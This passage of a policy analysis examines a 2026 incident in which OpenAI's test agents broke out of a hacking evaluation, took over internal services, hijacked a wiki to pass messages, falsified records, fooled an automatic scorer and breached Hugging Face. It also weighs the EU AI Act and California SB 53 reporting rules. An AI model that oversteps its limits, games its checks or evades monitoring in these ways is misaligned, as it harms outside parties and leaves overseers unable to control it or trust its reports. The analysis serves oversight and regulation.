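The agents were also fairly open about what they were doing. One wrote in its reasoning that it was attacking a third party and that this was arguably unauthorised. Others read the message board, called the plan unethical and refused to take part. Redwood researcher Greenblatt's (2026) summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive humans and mostly tried to fool the automatic scorer. Anyone who had read a few pages of what the agents wrote in time would have known to stop the test.

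The reviewers had to leave most of that reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They found that the model made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Agents had falsified entries in at least 7% of the roughly 1,300 agent records the reviewers examined, although all the cases they found were small experiments. I trust the broad picture, which fits OpenAI's own account, more than any single anecdote.

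### What the reviewers agreed not to examine

OpenAI and the reviewers settled on seven questions, all about which models were involved, what instructions they had, and what they did and why. They agreed to leave out:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how far the agents had got into other companies' systems
- the incidents during training in May, and the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July
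- how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern
- OpenAI's investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat

The review is a study of the agents, but the failures in the response were human. It therefore can't show why staff let the test continue on 27 June or whether the tests should have resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, while the private version had more than a hundred. The reviewers took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their review.

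METR also knew that a report which embarrassed OpenAI might discourage other companies from inviting reviewers. It admits that this influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. A reader's comment on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, blames OpenAI for the terms and asks for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash. The comparison is a good one because crash investigators examine the pilots' decisions and the airline's procedures as well as the aircraft, and they don't need the airline's invitation.

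METR wants independent investigators to have more access than it got here. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents and let the worst ones be investigated or reviewed by independent researchers who could run the models involved and study their training data. In this case the reviewers couldn't run the main model, because OpenAI had closed off access to it.

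### OpenAI's new response rules

Before the incident, OpenAI had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. In its report, OpenAI concedes that misbehaving agents don't fit neatly into either safety or security, so responding well may require several specialist teams. The company is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour, which is behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions, and has connected it to wider monitoring of agents' reasoning.

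The new rules work roughly like this:

1. **Notice.** When monitoring software surfaces worrying activity, the system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes.
2. **Paging.** The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. The people paged can end the experiment.
3. **Pause.** If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.
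4. **Decisions.** The plan will name who can pause or end a run, isolate systems, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve a restart.

OpenAI is also building software that would stop a test if nobody answered the page quickly.

The third rule is the most important change because staff would now need a reason to let the test continue, whereas in June they apparently needed a reason to stop it. The responders on 27 June had confirmed that the agents' activity was real, so they could not have dismissed the alert as false. If the alert counted as severe, the new rule would have required them to pause the test within half an hour of being paged.

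In August, OpenAI was still developing the framework that sorts alerts by severity, although it listed attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents among the behaviours it would cover. The 30-minute notice is a goal, and "expected to pause" is weaker than "must pause". A developer like Osprey could copy these rules in an afternoon, but it would still need to practise them. OpenAI's report describes automated tests of its security controls in some detail but doesn't mention a drill for the people who respond to alerts.

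The fourth rule addresses what went wrong between 5 and 7 July. Naming the person who approves a restart helps only if that person receives every earlier alert, including alerts other teams have closed.

### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI says that if its current monitoring had been running in July, it would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The alert would have gone out by the early hours of 10 July UTC. The claim is plausible, since the agents had been using the new message board since 8 July and often described their plans in plain words.

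It is also a favourable test, because OpenAI used hindsight to make the monitors in its investigation better at recognising the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. The next incident may look different. OpenAI doesn't say how much of that improvement is in the monitoring it now runs. No outsider has confirmed the figure, because METR's review didn't cover safeguards. In October, METR reported ways for agents to avoid OpenAI's monitoring.

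Even if the claim is true, it addresses only part of the problem. Staff received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, which was much more warning than a day. They investigated it and let the test continue. Better monitoring would have given OpenAI another chance to make the right decision, and the pause rule would have made that decision more likely.

### What OpenAI hasn't disclosed

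Other AI executives pressed OpenAI for details soon after its first statement. On 24 July, OpenAI promised a technical report but set no date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The report it later published is long and covers the agents' actions in unusual detail, but gives much less detail about what OpenAI's staff did.

OpenAI hasn't explained the reasons for the advice of 27 June, or whether and how news from the May team reached people higher up in the company. It says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its detection and response, but it hasn't committed to publishing the result. The report also gives no date on which OpenAI told Modal's customer or the account holder at the unnamed service, and it describes the response plan without reproducing it. According to METR's report, OpenAI removed some details of how the research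 model was trained and used.

*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, complains that the technical report includes essentially none of the models' reasoning in their own words and none of the employees' reasoning. The first complaint is a little unfair, because OpenAI's accompanying post quotes the agents repeatedly, but the second is right. Other developers would learn more from an honest account of why competent people read the alert and carried on than from more detail about the agents.

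OpenAI may have legal reasons for its silence, since a frank account would help anyone suing it.

### Investigations and lawsuits

Hugging Face went to law enforcement before it knew that the agents were OpenAI's. The first lawsuit over the incident came from a third party, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST wants an injunction against unauthorised access to other people's computers and against unfair business practices that threaten the public with serious harm. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

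LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to. It also relies on a state law, in force since 1 January 2026, that bars defendants who developed or used an AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

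That removes OpenAI's most obvious defence, but LASST still has to prove knowledge, not just negligence. It alleges that OpenAI's employees knew about the access or were wilfully blind to it. The events of May and 27 June help its case, since staff had seen agents get past their limits and let the work continue. But there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack on Hugging Face before 20 July.

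LASST also has to show that it itself was harmed. It argues that it had to divert work and resources to deal with the incident. Hugging Face would have had a far more direct claim.

On 12 November, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, filed a broader case against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face incident and stresses that OpenAI discovered it only days later. The plaintiffs also seek an injunction, under the same unfair competition law that LASST relies on. On 16 November, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California* (Farrell, 2026) reported a suit in the state over the incident.

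## The EU AI Act: risk management and reports of serious incidents

The plaintiffs in California rely on general laws against computer crime and unfair competition, but the EU has a law written for companies like OpenAI, the AI Act. It requires developers of very capable models to look for large-scale risks, reduce them and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

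### Duties for all models and for the most capable

The Act has rules for "general-purpose" models, which can do many tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Osprey-1, the invented model behind the chatbot Pip, is one. Osprey must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of what it trained the model on, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. It must also give information to the companies that build on the model.

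That last duty matters most to Greenway, the pharmacy chain whose medicines assistant runs on Osprey-1. If Osprey follows the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these models, it has 14 days to answer a request from Greenway unless it has a good reason for delay, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The documentation covers the model's design, its training data and the uses Osprey approves, so Greenway could find out whether Osprey approves medical uses.

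Developers of models with systemic risk, the EU's class for the most capable models, have heavier duties. A model is presumed to belong to this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can designate others, according to guidelines quoted by PPC Land (2025). A common estimate of this figure is six times the number of adjustable numbers in the model, multiplied by the number of pieces of text in its training. If Osprey's next model, Osprey-2, has 200 billion adjustable numbers and trains on 10 trillion pieces of text, the result is 1.2 × 10^25, just over the threshold. Osprey must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

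Osprey would then have four more duties, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* gives in full:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from developing the model
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay"
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack

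A different part of the Act covers "high-risk" uses of AI, whichever model they use. In July 2026 the EU postponed most of these rules. The rules for uses such as hiring, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, now start on 2 August 2028. If Greenway's assistant counts as a medical device because it advises on doses, Greenway has until then to comply. The EU did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

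### The Code's safety chapter, step by step

Article 55 sets no pass marks like those in China's standard, and words such as "adequate" leave much to interpretation. The Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the Commission in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Osprey would have to work through that chapter before releasing Osprey-2 in the EU.

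Osprey starts by writing a **framework**, which is like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework except that its contents are compulsory. In it, Osprey defines levels of risk, lists the safeguards for each level, names the people responsible and sets the points in training at which it will run quick tests. It must also estimate when its models will pass the highest level reached so far. According to the Future of Life Institute, the framework is due within four weeks of Osprey notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days. Osprey reviews the framework every year, or sooner if a serious incident or a near-miss casts doubt on it.

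The next step is **risk identification**. Osprey draws up its own list of large-scale risks, which must include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework three months before the Code appeared, but it then signed the Code, so it now has to assess manipulation for the EU. For each risk, Osprey writes scenarios, such as a criminal using Osprey-2 to shut down a hospital.

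In the **analysis**, Osprey tests the model against those scenarios and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate may be a number or a rating such as "low". After release, Osprey continues this work by monitoring user reports, code repositories and social media for signs of trouble. It must also give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions, including some with minimal safeguards, and may not retaliate against those who test and publish in good faith. Osprey picks the evaluators but must publish its selection criteria.

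The next step is the **acceptance decision**. Suppose Osprey has decided that a model able to complete 30% of a set of hard hacking exercises would be too dangerous without stronger safeguards. Testers often fail to bring out everything a model can do, so Osprey subtracts a safety margin of 10 points. Osprey-2 scores 24%, which is below the limit but inside the margin, so Osprey may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk. The weakness of this process is that Osprey chose both the limit and the margin, though it must justify them to the AI Office.

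The **safeguards** can include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, monitoring its use and releasing it in stages. Osprey must also protect the model's files from theft, including by its own staff, until it publishes or deletes them. After adding safeguards, it repeats the assessment, starting from risk identification.

Finally, Osprey sends the AI Office a **model report** before release. The report describes the risks, tests, safeguards, any outside evaluations and the reasons for going ahead, and Osprey updates it when the risks change. When OpenAI released Astra, it kept its fullest safeguards report from the public, so giving a regulator a detailed safety case is a real improvement. But the AI Office doesn't have to approve the report, and the company still decides whether to release the model.

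### Who signed, and what a signature is worth

Most of the relevant developers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. By August 2025 they included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

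A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with Article 55. A company that hasn't signed must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate, which probably means more questions and more paperwork. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. Signing doesn't give a company immunity, and a formal European standard would give developers more protection, because following one creates a legal presumption of compliance.

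Article 55 applies to any systemic-risk model Meta offers in the EU, even though Meta refused to sign the Code. Meta could argue that its own risk assessment is as good as the Code's. It would be harder to argue that "without undue delay" means a month when its competitors have agreed to report within days.

### What counts as serious, and how fast to report it

DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

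- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The phrase "directly or indirectly" is the most useful to a regulator, because a chatbot's answer usually leads to harm only when a person acts on it.

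The Code turns "without undue delay" into four deadlines of 2, 5, 10 and 15 days, depending on the outcome. Each deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough. Osprey learned of the wrong painkiller doses on 24 March and told the authorities on 7 April. If Osprey-1 had been a systemic-risk model and a child had suffered serious harm, the limit would have been 15 days and Osprey would have reported one day early. If the child had died, the limit would have been 10 days and the report would have been four days late.

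According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the first report covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the evidence, the company's response, and any action the company recommends to the authorities. If the company doesn't know something yet, it records that. It sends an update every four weeks until the incident is over, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report adds the root cause and any related patterns, such as earlier near-misses.

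### The deadlines applied to Hugging Face

OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July 2026, so the deadlines would have fallen on these dates.

| What the model led to | Deadline | Counted from 20 July | Does the Hugging Face incident fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 22 July | No public sign of it |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model | 5 days | 25 July | Yes |
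| A death | 10 days | 30 July | No |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 4 August | Arguably, because of the stolen data and damaged systems |

OpenAI had until Saturday 25 July to send the Commission the information the Code asks for. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents before announcing them. OpenAI made its announcement on 21 July, so it told the Commission within about a day. If that message contained the required information, OpenAI met the deadline easily.

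If OpenAI filed its first report on 25 July, an update would have been due by 22 August. The deadline for the final report depends on when the incident ended. If it ended on 29 July, when OpenAI found the last copy of the research model still running, the final report would have been due by 27 September. OpenAI published a technical report a month before that date.

An earlier deadline may also have passed unnoticed. On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident over the agents' takeover of its internal software service. If OpenAI had recognised this as a serious breach involving its models, its report would have been due within five days, by 10 July. The agents extracted the first secrets from Hugging Face the next day. A report to Brussels wouldn't have stopped the agents by itself, but someone at OpenAI would have had to write down the chain of events, which nobody had yet pieced together.

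### Whether OpenAI had to report it

OpenAI had a reasonable argument for saying nothing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never released. *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, an explanatory paragraph of the Act reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, likewise says that developers' duties should begin once their models are on the market.

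The best reply is that the other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling in Europe, as the European Digital SME Alliance, a lobby group for small technology companies, pointed out. The exemption covers only the time before a model's release. Switching off Sol's safeguards for testing doesn't make it a different model, though OpenAI might argue that customers don't get it in that form. It also doesn't matter that Sol did less of the damage than the research model, because the definition includes harm caused indirectly.

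Two other replies are weaker. The first is that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which would include Hugging Face's servers. However, the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had planned to keep its agents inside one. The second relies on the Act's *Recital 115*, which expects a report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". That suggests lawmakers were thinking of incidents that happen before a model's release, but a recital can't override the Act's articles.

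The third reply is that using a model inside the company may count as placing it on the market. The Commission told MLex (2026) that it might, and that it would decide case by case. Recital 97, as published by Mishcon de Reya, partly supports this, since it exempts some purely internal uses but adds that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Apollo Research treats work done before any deployment as exempt, but not deployment inside the company. On that view, the Act could cover a model that OpenAI's engineers rely on every day even if no customer ever sees it, but probably wouldn't cover one that OpenAI is still testing.

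OpenAI could also have denied that the harm was serious. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention them. A regulator would have to argue that taking private data breached a fundamental right, or that an attack on 41 servers seriously harmed Hugging Face's property. Both arguments are plausible but not certain. Denying that the harm was serious would have looked bad, though, because OpenAI had signed the Code, which lists cyberattacks among the events to report.

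*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. That seems right. If every agent had run on the unreleased model, Hugging Face would have suffered much the same attack, but OpenAI would have had a much better case for not reporting it.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the law would need updating if the exemption were that broad. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that the Act can't be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent escapes. He is right about what the law ought to do, but his reading is hard to reconcile with the text.

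A small change to the law would fix this. Osprey already has to notify the Commission when Osprey-2 crosses the computing threshold, which may be months before release. Lawmakers could make the duty to report serious incidents start on the same day. They wouldn't need to regulate ordinary research, and a developer whose experiments stayed inside its own laboratory would have nothing to report.

### The wiki and RubyGems

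Two other episodes tested how OpenAI interprets its duty. In the spring of 2026, its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for about two months to pass messages to one another, in roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Two days later the Commission said that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report had arrived.

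Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. On 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that the company had not. The earlier account is better supported because it quotes Regnier by name as saying "beyond the incident report, we remain in close contact with OpenAI", which implies that there was a report.

OpenAI may not have been required to file a serious incident report, since the agents stole nothing from the wiki and nobody has shown any measurable harm. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) suggests that a company might file anyway because, under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. OpenAI had also just promised to disclose more, so a narrow reading of the law would have looked awkward.

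In September, independent security researchers published evidence that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software written in the Ruby programming language. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it couldn't confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report.

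OpenAI notified the authorities about Hugging Face but did not formally report RubyGems, even though the RubyGems activity came first. That is defensible if OpenAI's version is correct, since harmless use of a public website isn't a serious incident. Even if the researchers are right, a failed attempt may cause none of the harms in the definition. Under the Code, OpenAI would still have to consider such a near-miss when it reviews its framework and updates its model reports, but it wouldn't have to send the AI Office a separate report.

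This leaves OpenAI to judge its own agents' conduct before the regulator sees the evidence. OpenAI also had to notice that conduct first, and in both cases the public learned of it from outsiders. The Code suggests monitoring public forums and software repositories for signs of how people use a model. Hennis notes that such monitoring could have found the agents on the wiki. It might also have caught the activity at RubyGems. A duty to report near-misses briefly, perhaps in a quarterly list, would let the AI Office check the company's judgment without requiring a full investigation of each one.

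### What the Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and require a developer to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Commission itself lists restriction and recall among its powers, so Barry Scannell, a lawyer who advises the Irish government on AI, went too far when he told MLex that the AI Office can't restrict models. But he has a point in saying that its powers end with fines, because a developer that refuses to restrict or recall a model faces a fine, and copies of an openly published model would stay online whatever the developer did.

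The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover below 500 million euros could therefore pay more than 3%, while one with a turnover of 20 billion could pay up to 600 million. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* requires the Commission to find that the company acted intentionally or negligently before fining it. The Commission can also fine a company that ignores its questions, gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model.

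Further procedural rules took effect on 10 August. They cover how the Commission appoints independent experts to test a model, and how a company can see the case file and respond to preliminary findings before any fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A developer's employees can report suspected violations through a secure channel, and companies that build on other developers' models, such as Greenway, have a separate channel for complaints about those models.

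The Commission has few people for this work. According to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, the enforcing unit had 36 people when the powers began. A panel of 60 independent experts supports them, but reading model reports from every large developer would keep the unit busy even in a year without incidents. The Commission says it prefers technical talks with developers and will use its formal powers where talks aren't enough.

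### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. They were titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who represents AI developers in the EU. MLex reported that more than 30 companies received requests. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

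Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said in October that requests to the developers of the most advanced models covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Among other things, the AI Office wanted to know whether developers run models in environments that the models can't break out of. Virkkunen didn't name the companies, but Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Both had voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office found insufficient. Anthropic was included because its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests of their hacking ability. The company disclosed this on 30 July.

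In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, which OpenAI had admitted was true of Astra.

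The question about the number of incidents may be the most valuable. An honest answer would have to include cases like RubyGems, whether or not the company thought them serious enough to report. The answers would also let the AI Office compare what OpenAI and Anthropic each consider a serious incident.

Requests for information are an early step, and the Commission can send them without opening proceedings that might end in a fine. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society and two other nonprofits, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged the Commission to be ready to use everything from its own evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including how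 much computing power a company has used and what its tests found.

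## California, New York and Illinois: published safety frameworks and incident reports

The United States has no federal law like the EU AI Act, so its main rules for frontier models come from three states. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Each requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report the most serious incidents. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California officials decided that SB 53 didn't require a report.

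### Whom SB 53 covers

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. That is ten times the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk, so Osprey-2, the invented model that used 1.2 × 10^25 operations, is covered by the EU's rules but not by California's. If Osprey then builds Osprey-3, with 600 billion adjustable numbers and 30 trillion pieces of training text, the same rough estimate gives about 1.08 × 10^26 operations. Osprey becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training, because the law counts the computing power that a company intends to use.

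The fuller duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting affiliated companies. If Osprey had revenue of $300 million, it would still have to publish basic facts about Osprey-3, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the section on fines covers only large developers, so the state couldn't fine Osprey for ignoring these duties.

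A fixed computing threshold may become outdated, since developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing power. California's Department of Technology must therefore recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions.

### What a large developer must publish

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes how it handles ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessments, incident response and the security of unreleased models. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them. The developer must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

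When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses, restrictions and supported languages. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators could meet that last requirement by saying so. A system card can serve as the report.

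A large developer must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. The summaries stay confidential. Requiring them is one of the law's better ideas, because a developer may use a model on its own systems long before customers see it.

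Fines can reach $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. For a company just over the revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with a maximum of 3% under the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

### Protection for employees who report danger

SB 53 protects employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If such an employee is fired and shows that the report contributed to the decision, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it.

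Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed who qualifies for protection. An engineer who learns of a danger but doesn't work on such risks has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking. SB 53 also doesn't protect disclosures to outside evaluators such as METR, which could matter in disputes like the one over OpenAI's dismissals in October.

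### The four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

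That definition affects which incidents a developer has to report.

| Critical safety incident | Does the Hugging Face intrusion fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its adjustable numbers), changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury | No known death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm | It was a cyberattack without human oversight, but there is no sign of harm on the required scale |
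| The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but there is no known death or injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

A developer must report such an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but from 2027 Cal OES must produce an anonymised annual summary for the legislature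 and the governor.

The list leaves out most of the harm that chatbots have been accused of causing. If Pip gave wrong painkiller doses that killed a hundred children, SB 53 would not require Osprey to report the deaths, because Pip would not have helped with a weapon, committed a crime or escaped anyone's control. The EU's Code of Practice would require a report after a single death.

### Why officials said Hugging Face fell below the threshold

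Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a California Assembly hearing on AI and cybersecurity on 10 August 2026 that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local, the local news site that published the article, that the law was never meant to cover every security breach at an AI developer.

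Snow was right about the first three kinds, because they require death, injury or catastrophic harm and the agents stole data and passwords. The fourth kind is much harder to dismiss, and Mission Local doesn't report any detailed reasoning from him about it.

California's law excludes evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, and nobody had asked the agents to falsify records or create hidden administrator accounts on OpenAI's own network. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstates the exclusion when it says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

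OpenAI would still have had two good arguments. First, the outside reviewers found that the agents' attempts at deception mostly targeted the automatic scorer and seldom seemed aimed at people. Second, the law doesn't explain what counts as "materially increased catastrophic risk", and stealing test answers is far less serious than killing 50 people. But a model that can break into another company without permission could do much more harm with a different goal. Cal OES should at least have explained why it thought the fourth kind didn't apply.

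The background paper for the hearing, the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), said that developers must report incidents resulting in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It left out deception, so the legislators may not have known to ask about it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, complained at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

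Even a broader definition might not have led to a report in time. If SB 53 had covered the agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal software service, which OpenAI discovered on 5 July, the report would have been due by 20 July, the day OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face. With a 72-hour deadline, Cal OES would have received the report by 8 July, about two and a half days before the agents extracted their first secrets from the company.

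### The bill that Newsom vetoed

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It would have covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Developers would have had to assess whether their models could cause mass death or cripple infrastructure, keep the ability to shut them down, and hire outside auditors every year.

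Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident because the bill had several triggers. He has a good case. The bill would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted without a user asking it to and this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if that harm never occurred. OpenAI might have disputed whether the intrusion increased the risk enough.

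Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, argues that California could already have been setting up mandatory audits and requiring measures against loss of control. It is unclear whether the bill would have prevented the intrusion. An auditor might have noticed that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its hacking tests closely, or might have visited months earlier and looked at something else.

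Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give people "a false sense of security". This was a reasonable worry, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same computing threshold and requires less of the companies above it. The California Assembly's analysis called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor". Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

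Eight members of Congress from California urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, calling its concerns hypothetical. Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local after the hack that they didn't regret urging the veto. Khanna wants a federal AI safety institute to regulate reinforcement learning instead.

### The attorney general's investigation

California can also use laws other than SB 53 against OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident and, at the end of September, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He said he was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

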